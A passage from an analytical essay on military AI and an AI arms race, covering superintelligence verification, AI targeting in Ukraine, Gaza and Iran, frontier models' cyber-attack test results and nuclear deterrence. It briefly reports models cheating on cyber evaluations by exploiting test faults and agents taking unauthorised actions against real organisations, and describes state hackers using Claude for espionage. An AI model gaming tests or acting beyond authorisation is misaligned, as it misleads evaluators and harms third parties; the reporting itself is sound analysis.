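An example from Katzke and Futerman supports this reply. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will race. It would hold back only if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

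Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement could work without perfect verification, because the more dangerous a race looks, the more uncertainty each side can accept. For example, if Washington saw a 50 percent chance of losing control in a race, it could accept up to a 50 percent chance that China would cheat. If it put the chance of losing control at 10 percent, it would need fairly good verification. The quality of verification needed therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is, and experts disagree widely about that.

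Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025 they saw little sign that either the US or the Chinese government was racing to AGI. Their argument answers the claim that a race is inevitable, but a government that fears a secret project will still want proof that there isn't one.

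Katzke and Futerman think verification is possible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further checks. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument published in AI Frontiers, proposes that the two governments start with talks and perhaps later create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

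They base this on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not part of everyday economic life. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general does not meet these conditions but think a superintelligence project would.

Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspections would expose too many military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to identify, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. These measures would not reveal a superintelligence project inside a commercial company. Companies that hope to build superintelligence also sell the models they train in the process, and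 nobody can tell from a satellite image whether a data centre is training the next chatbot or running AI systems that design their own successors.

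## What AI has changed in recent wars

Armed forces have used AI in recent fighting in Ukraine, Gaza, Venezuela and Iran, and the US Air Force has tested its performance against that of its own staff. Most of this AI was far simpler than the systems that supporters and critics of an AI race argue about, but some of their claims can be checked against its use. Finding targets faster, hitting them more often, destroying them more cheaply and making an opponent give way are different achievements, and the strength of the evidence varies widely among them.

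### Ukraine: guidance on the final approach

Ukraine's usual attack drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Jamming, hills and moving targets often make the pilot miss near the end of the flight, so guidance software takes over at that point. The pilot still chooses the target on the screen, typically when the drone is about a kilometre away from it. A chip on the drone then tracks the target's image and steers the drone towards it without needing the radio link.

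The main figures on hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS. It is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 percent for guided ones, so a mission needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

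These estimates come from interviews rather than a trial. The manufacturers sell guidance systems, and Bondar used to advise Ukraine's government, according to GZERO's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so it only about doubles their hit rate, compared with a roughly fivefold increase for average pilots. If the reported rate with guidance counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, it overstates the gain. A hit also means landing within a "reasonable radius" of a tank or trench, which may not destroy it. Even half the reported improvement would be large, however, and soldiers can learn to use the guidance in a day or less, which matters to an army short of people.

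If guidance makes a drone five times as likely to hit, it lowers the cost per hit as long as the guided drone costs less than five times as much as one without guidance. Guidance only about doubles a very good pilot's hit rate, so for that pilot the limit is about twice as much. The added equipment is a small computer and a digital camera, so a guided drone probably costs well under five times as much.

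Few drones had this equipment at first. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. The article called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But it also says guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit. At that rate, putting guidance on half the drones would multiply hits by only 2 to 2.5, unless the total number of drones also rose.

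Russia has technology similar to Ukraine's. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described both sides' use of AI on drones as limited, and listed narrow tasks such as target locking and flying without GPS. AI guidance may well have helped Ukraine's smaller army hold its lines. But the war was in its fifth year by April 2026, and neither side had imposed its terms.

### Gaza: more targets than people could check

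Israel had plenty of bombs and aircraft for its war in Gaza, and AI gave it more targets. The Habsora system, or the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack, while Lavender identifies people it rates as likely militants. Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026), an article sharply hostile to Israel, reports that a third system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked such people so that the air force could strike after they returned home.

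Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army's targeting software had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, while people had previously produced about 50 a year. He was praising a system the army had introduced under his command, and his figures don't measure the quality of the targets.

The best-known error rate for an AI targeting system comes from the Israeli magazine +972, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers in 2024 about a system called Lavender. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, that officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each one, and that a check of several hundred names had found about 10 percent to be wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers were anonymous, and the army denied using AI to identify militants,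 saying Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The 10 percent figure also covers only errors about whether a person belonged to a militant group. It does not include strikes that missed the person, or relatives and neighbours killed by a correctly aimed bomb. Those deaths depended mainly on commanders' judgement about how many civilians they were willing to kill for each target, rather than on a prediction.

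When a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, Hamas had lost most of its leaders but still controlled part of Gaza and had not disarmed. Israel got its last living hostages back in exchange for prisoners. Despite overwhelming superiority in AI and in nearly everything else, Israel had achieved only some of its aims after two years.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The largest test of AI in targeting so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images. The system puts these on a map with other intelligence, which at US Central Command came from 179 sources in 2024. A user chooses a target, compares the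 available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Language models let users ask questions in plain English and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

Much of the gain seems to come from putting all the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If so, software that collected the data instantly would make them about 33 times faster, even if AI did none of the analysis. Cukor is promoting his own project and his percentages are probably rough, but they suggest that good data links could matter more than the best model.

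In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS says the first-day total was ten times what was possible before the AI system Maven, but does not give the earlier figure. Heavy bombing does not require AI. In about a month of 2003, the US-led coalition used more than 29,000 bombs and missiles against Iraq without any such system, though this count is not directly comparable with the Iran figures because several weapons may hit one target.

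The figures imply that the pace fell by about two-thirds after the first day, to an average of about 320 targets a day for the rest of the 38 days. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Planners can spend months preparing a first-day list. Afterwards, the software could presumably still suggest targets in seconds, so the limit was probably aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets.

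There is better evidence that AI saved time and staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of the main US targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, though the corps was not under fire. RTÉ reported that during the Iran war Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, and that people would always make the final decision. Lieutenant General Michael Conley credited AI with cutting the time to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Both men command forces that use these tools and have reason to praise them, but Conley's claim is specific, and such a warning could save an aircraft.

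How much the language models added is much less clear. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven with Anthropic's Claude proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. In June, a Pentagon official said in a court filing that xAI's Grok had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. This confirms that a language model took part, but "supported" could mean anything from choosing targets to tidying reports. An anonymous official from the agency that analyses satellite images said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed.

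### Whether faster targeting was accurate

The Pentagon has published no error rate for its strikes on Iran. On the first day, an American missile apparently hit a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts it at over 170. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

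Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting, reports that the coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency and that the school had been separate from a neighbouring military site since about 2017. A better language model would not have corrected the old entry unless somebody had asked it to compare it with recent images. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing practice.

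An earlier case shows that software can detect a vehicle as intended without showing who is inside. During the 2019 American raid in Syria that killed the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). American helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

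Shabibi, writing for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, found no evidence that Maven had reduced such harm in Somalia after it arrived there in December 2017. The headline says that harm increased, but that does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it and President Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia earlier in 2017.

### What the United States got for it

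The war with Iran casts doubt on the claim by Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, that a system that cuts the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Strikes on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Yet O'Connor reported in late November that Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's election defeats that month.

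Cooper's account and O'Connor's can both be right. American forces destroyed much of Iran's military power by brute force, but this did not make Iran do what Washington wanted. In July, Cooper told the White House that he had mostly exhausted his target list, according to sources cited by Axios. More speed would have helped little by then. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

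The war is evidence that a large advantage in AI-assisted targeting is not enough to make even a much weaker state give in. AI may still have been useful, because without it the United States might have lost more aircraft and ended up no closer to a settlement.

The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 ended better for Washington. Press reports say that American forces used Claude through a Palantir system, but the accounts by CSIS and Anews do not describe what Claude did, and it may have done little more than summarise documents. The United States also captured Maduro by brute force rather than coercion, using commandos and aircraft that it would have had without AI.

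### Tests against people

Experiments can measure what AI adds more clearly than wars can, because wars have no control group. The table shows two planning experiments from the Air Force's DASH series and two dogfighting trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

| Test | Task | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
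| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan responses to unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled ship | 97 percent of the best tool's plans workable, in under a minute | 48 percent workable, in about 19 minutes |
| Simulated dogfights, August 2020 | Shoot down an F-16 with guns | 5 wins | 0 wins |
| Real flights, December 2022 to September 2023 | Fly a modified F-16, eventually against one with a human pilot | 21 flights, no winner announced | No winner announced |

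Some of the plans that AI software produced quickly in the Air Force's DASH-2 test were bad. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software could, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor when clouds would blind it. The Pentagon rated the software as accurate as people and reported that two companies had each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also mentioned a tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before a possible fix. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and checking all 6,000 would take far longer than generating them.

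DASH-3 is more impressive because AI was better as well as faster. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account, which compares the best of several tools with typical human results. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best people, or all the tools with typical people. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described other limits in an interview with Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Most participants knew air operations but had to solve problems from several kinds of warfare within an hour, using about 20 pages of new material and unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems. One participant had only two years' training. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and the written guidance so that its software could read them.

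Generating options is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for making an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The simulation could not fully include weather, which had caused errors in DASH-2. The result is still relevant because real staff officers face unfamiliar problems under pressure. However, Ohlund's team develops the system that would use these tools, and an independent test with classified data and an enemy who tries to deceive the software would be more convincing. A larger experiment followed in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that early results again showed faster decisions, though analysis was continuing.

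The simulated dogfights favoured AI in other ways. The program knew exactly where its opponent was, which real sensors could not guarantee, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. It also fought only with guns, while modern fighters usually fire missiles from much further away. The later flights showed that AI could control a real fighter close to another one. Pilots stayed on board and did not have to take over during the dogfights, but the flights do not show whether AI fought better than a person, because no score was published. Pilots may also refuse AI help. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him.

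### Better models or more factories

Some observers draw the opposite lesson from Ukraine, that large numbers of cheap weapons matter more than good software. Which matters more depends largely on the defence. Suppose a base has enough interceptors to shoot down 40 drones. If one side sends 50 drones and 75 percent of those that get through hit, it can expect about 8 hits. If the other side sends 150 and only 15 percent of those that get through hit, it can expect about 17. Without the interceptors, the first side would do better, with about 38 hits to the second side's 23.

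| Interceptors | Hits by 50 accurate drones | Hits by 150 inaccurate drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 16.5 |

If the defender has no interceptors, a small force of accurate drones does more damage than a larger, less accurate one. Interceptors reverse this because they stop most of the smaller force before it arrives. Guidance also runs on small models and cheap chips, as Gupta and Reddie pointed out, so the side with more factories can probably add it to its drones. Encrypting the guidance software slows an enemy's efforts to copy it but does not stop the enemy from training its own.

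Russia's campaign supports part of this argument. Russia sharply increased its launches of Shahed attack drones from September 2024, according to Ukrainian air force data in a CSIS brief (2025). A soldier quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that Russian drones hit two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk in 2025, forcing Ukrainian soldiers to bring up supplies on foot. But Ukraine did not surrender, so large numbers of cheap drones have not solved the problem of coercion either.

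Manufacturing can give a country leverage even in a war it isn't fighting. China has banned the sale of important drone parts to Ukraine, and Ukrainian manufacturers had to adjust. China's production of military drones also worries American officials. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian) reports that after a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for unmanned combat drones was behind China's. They pressed companies to speed up, and the weapons maker Anduril opened a production line in Ohio three months early. A parade does not show how many aircraft work or how fast China can replace them, and the Pentagon was asking for over $13 billion for autonomous systems. According to the article, it is unclear which country is ahead.

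China's capacity to build drones matters less if the drones cannot reach the battle. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, far beyond the range of most small quadcopters. These would become useful after a landing, or if ships carried them across. Larger drones can make the crossing, but they cost more and are harder to build by the million. China would still be fighting close to its own factories, while the United States would have to bring most of its weapons across the Pacific.

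### How far the evidence applies to China

Iran and Hamas could do little to stop American and Israeli aircraft from watching and bombing them. China could attack the satellites and data links that feed a system like Maven, and the Chinese military plans to do so. If only 20 of 179 data sources kept working, the software would still be fast, but it might provide little useful information. China also has capable AI, so its targeting would be speeding up too.

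These wars also provide little evidence about the value of a lead in frontier models. Ukraine's drones use tiny models, and nobody has published a test that separates the contribution of Claude or Grok in Iran from the contributions of computer vision and better-organised data. A future system that could plan a whole campaign might be much more valuable, and this evidence doesn't rule that out.

Speed could matter more over Taiwan, where the main targets would be moving ships, than it did in Iran, where many were buildings. Stopping an invasion fleet would also be a matter of brute force, though the defenders would still need enough missiles. Using the same advantage to compel China to make concessions would be far harder. Strikes on 13,000 targets did not make Iran give in, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

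## Cyber operations and frontier models

Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much language models, as opposed to aircraft and better-organised data, contributed to the bombing of Iran. A model's contribution to a cyber operation is easier to judge, because the model can do most of the work itself. Cyber operations are also the most direct way for a government to use a better general model against a rival.

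Hacking consists largely of reading, writing and testing software, which AI companies already train their models to do for paying customers. Training a model to program better also makes it better at hacking, even if the company doesn't intend this, and a government can use the result without building a factory. Success is also easy to check, because an attempt to break into a computer either gives the attacker control or fails, so a model can practise without a person to grade it. Pruet and colleagues claim that deep learning will solve any challenge with a measurable result, given enough computing power and data. That is probably too sweeping, but it applies much better to hacking than to judging whether Beijing is bluffing.

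Cyberattacks are also cheap to scale up, whereas a second missile costs nearly as much as the first. A flaw in a popular program exists on every machine that runs the same version, and a state can run thousands of copies of one model.

Knowledge of a particular target is harder to copy. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian plant around 2010. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of that plant's machinery. A better model does not give attackers such knowledge unless someone has already stolen it.

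### What the tests measured

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed measurements of frontier models' cyber capabilities. Its best-known test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

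AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three. The newer Mythos also finished AISI's other range, which simulates a network with industrial equipment, in three of 10 attempts.

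AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of how quickly this length doubles fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

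The size of their lead is uncertain. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure its limit. AISI also caps the amount of text a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what a state with plenty of chips could do. Cheating can have the opposite effect, because a model that succeeds by exploiting a fault in the test instead of the target gets a score that overstates its skill. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

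### A test range and a defended network

In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to the network, and the designers have ensured that it can reach the end. Nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A military network may also have no connection to the internet, run unfamiliar equipment, and be monitored by staff around the clock.

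The lack of alarms in the tests matters because a model can improve its odds by trying repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts has an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and a full attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI only about $85. On a defended network, the first failure may alert the defenders, who can then block the way in.

The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a common browser, but it solved none of the hardest challenges and had no success against fully hardened targets. It improved at nearly everything except evasion, where its score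 rose only from 51 to 52 percent. If attacking a defended network requires evasion in a way that attacking a test range does not, the headline scores exaggerate military progress. Irregular sells such testing and worked with OpenAI on the assessment, though neither fact would explain the flat evasion score.

### How far behind Chinese models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed American models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model, China's GLM-5.2, was released in June and matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, this lag means the leading closed models can handle tasks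 about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can.

This estimate covers only past progress, however. GLM-5.2 had caught up with American models from before the jump in April, and AISI did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. A second Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared in July, and AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together.

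| Model | Average steps completed out of 32 | Complete runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version, April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

Measured by average steps, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. It did much worse at turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found no verified successes on the test where GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 challenges. Kimi K3 therefore seems further behind in the hardest skill,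 which matters most against a well-protected target, than the five-month gap suggests.

These are public models, and the PLA may have versions that it has trained further on its own data. AISI also did not try to get the best performance out of the Chinese models. They are cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a full attempt by GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for one by DeepSeek V4-Pro. $85 would therefore buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts, but more attempts help only if the model can sometimes get past the step where it usually gets stuck.

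### What states have done with these models

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects American military and classified networks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, the agency's parent department, had called the company a supply chain risk.

In June Senator Mark Warner said that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours." Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* cites a correction from an unnamed official, who said the model had identified certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. This more cautious account fits the published tests better, but it still suggests that classified networks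 had many flaws their owners had missed.

Public evidence shows that the NSA is trying to use Mythos against foreign networks, but not that it has succeeded. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA, but Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether Mythos was active in offensive missions. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* summarizes an August New York Times report in which officials said the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Tests of whether it could break into highly protected networks were still under way. A recently departed official compared giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament".

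Access to the model has depended on politics. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some NSA staff lost access to the newer version in June. DiMolfetta later reported that by August the agency had a central role in the government's voluntary testing programme and wanted access to every company's models.

China has used American models too. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic said that a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Claude's output also included false information,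 such as passwords that did not work.

Outside researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical evidence for them to check its account. If Anthropic's account is right, the group exposed its operations to an American company that could cut it off. By mid-2026, the group could have run a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, where no company would see what it was doing. In October 2026, the NSA, the FBI and others warned about Chinese government-linked hackers who combine automated and hands-on methods (NSA 2026). The automated methods need not involve language models, since hackers automated their work long before such models existed.

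### Whether cyber power coerces

Spying and sabotage can help a state without changing what its opponent decides to do. Most scholars who have studied cyber coercion doubt that it often works. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke identifies a problem with making the threat. A rival may not believe a government that threatens unspecified damage to its power grid, but if the government proves its claim by describing how it would get in, the rival can repair the flaw. A nuclear-armed state avoids this problem because it can display its missiles without making them less effective.

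The effects of cyberattacks are also hard to predict. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within about six hours by operating equipment by hand. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program aimed at Ukraine, but it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too. To coerce a victim, an attacker must be able to inflict serious harm until the victim complies and then stop it, and neither attack gave Russia that control.

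Slow attribution helps a state that only wants to do damage, because investigators may need weeks or months to identify the attacker. A state making a demand, however, has to say who it is, so the victim knows whom to punish.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan conclude in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that cyber power has little coercive effect alone but can add to other kinds of pressure. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness found that about 6 percent of 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 had produced a concession. This figure is a poor estimate of how often cyber threats fail, because many of the operations were spying and involved no demand.

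Criminals are much more successful at cyber coercion. In 2021 a gang locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States, and the company paid about $4.4 million. Ransomware avoids the problem that Gartzke describes because the harm has already begun, so the victim doesn't need to be convinced. The attacker promises to end the harm in return for payment, which is compellence as Schelling described it. But the gang demanded a sum that was small compared with the company's losses, and the company couldn't hit back. A government asked to abandon an ally would be giving up much more, and it can retaliate.

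AI could weaken Gartzke's objection. If a model can find new flaws quickly, a state can reveal one to prove its ability and still have others in reserve. The victim could repair that flaw but would still have to fear others it has not found. This depends on the supply of flaws lasting, and the victim would use its own models to find and repair them.

Using AI agents in a cyberattack makes it less credible for a state to promise that it will stop if the target complies. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions, and AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Ransomware operators can restore access once they are paid, but a state that cannot keep its agents on the chosen target, or call them off, has a weapon more like NotPetya, which spread far beyond Ukraine and left victims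 no way to recover their data by paying.

### The case of Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft exposed in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, which has major US bases. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its targets and behaviour made little sense for spying. Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, looks more like ordinary espionage against telephone companies. Beijing denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon and has called it an American invention.

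For years China hid its access and demanded nothing, so this was not coercion. Secrecy made sense for using brute force at the start of a war, when attacks on ports and railways could slow American forces on their way to Taiwan.

The intrusions became more like a threat once they were discovered. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about them at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as an admission and a warning over Taiwan. Washington still announced more than $10 billion in arms sales to Taiwan in December 2025, so any attempt to end such sales had failed. Nothing has yet tested whether the intrusions would make an American president less willing to fight for the island.

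The case supports part of Gartzke's argument. Once the agencies knew what to look for, they published advice on finding the hackers, and the FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of home and office routers. But exposure did not end the threat, because many small utilities lack the staff to search their networks, and nobody can prove that the hackers have gone.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told The New York Times that AI could dramatically increase the speed and scale of such attacks. Scale would matter most, because blackouts in 50 cities would be much harder to repair by hand than one in western Ukraine. They would also look more like an act of war and could unite Americans behind a fight many had wanted to avoid.

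### Attack, defence and a lead of months

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can repair important software before attackers find its flaws. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own cloud systems. Defenders have an advantage here because they can inspect their own systems openly and repeat a failed test without raising an alarm.

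Whether a lead in models helps defence depends on how fast the defender fixes software flaws. Suppose each side finds every flaw as soon as it has a good enough model, the two sides use different software, and both take equally long to fix a flaw. The figures are invented.

| US lead | Time to repair | US networks open to China | Chinese networks open to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | Never | 8 months |
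| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 1 month | 12 months | 11 months | 13 months |

In every row, the lead gives the United States more time to attack, but it fully protects American networks only if repairs take less time than the lead lasts. A large cloud company might manage that. A town waterworks with old industrial equipment often cannot switch it off to install an update. By June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to 150 organisations in 15 countries, while the United States alone has roughly 150,000 public water systems. Software makers can send fixes to everyone who uses their products, but the waterworks still has to install them.

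The two countries also share a lot of software. Telling a company about a flaw therefore helps protect Chinese networks as well as American ones, but if the NSA keeps the flaw for an attack, American networks stay open to anyone else who finds it. The NSA kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until a tool that exploited it leaked in 2017 and was used in both NotPetya and a North Korean attack that disrupted British hospitals. With Chinese models only months behind American ones, Chinese hackers are likely to find the same flaws soon, which makes keeping them secret riskier.

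A lead of months would be awkward to use for coercion, because the United States would have to make its demand while its access still worked, and Beijing would have a reason to delay while it repaired its networks. The United States could renew its access if American companies kept their lead and continued to release better models, but hacking could also end that lead. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for the security of AI. Their first choice was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI systems. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies, but the concern is reasonable. A Chinese group that stole a finished American model could close the gap in a single operation and then use the model to search American networks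 for unrepaired flaws.

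## Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

As long as both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons, neither could dictate to the other by stealing an AI model or causing a blackout. Nuclear retaliation is therefore the hardest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, writes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that before 1945 a country's safety from invasion depended on how its army and economy compared with its enemies'. North Korea has about 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Governments accept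 the most risk when their own survival is at stake, so a few warheads protect a regime much better than they protect its claim to a reef or its objection to an arms sale.

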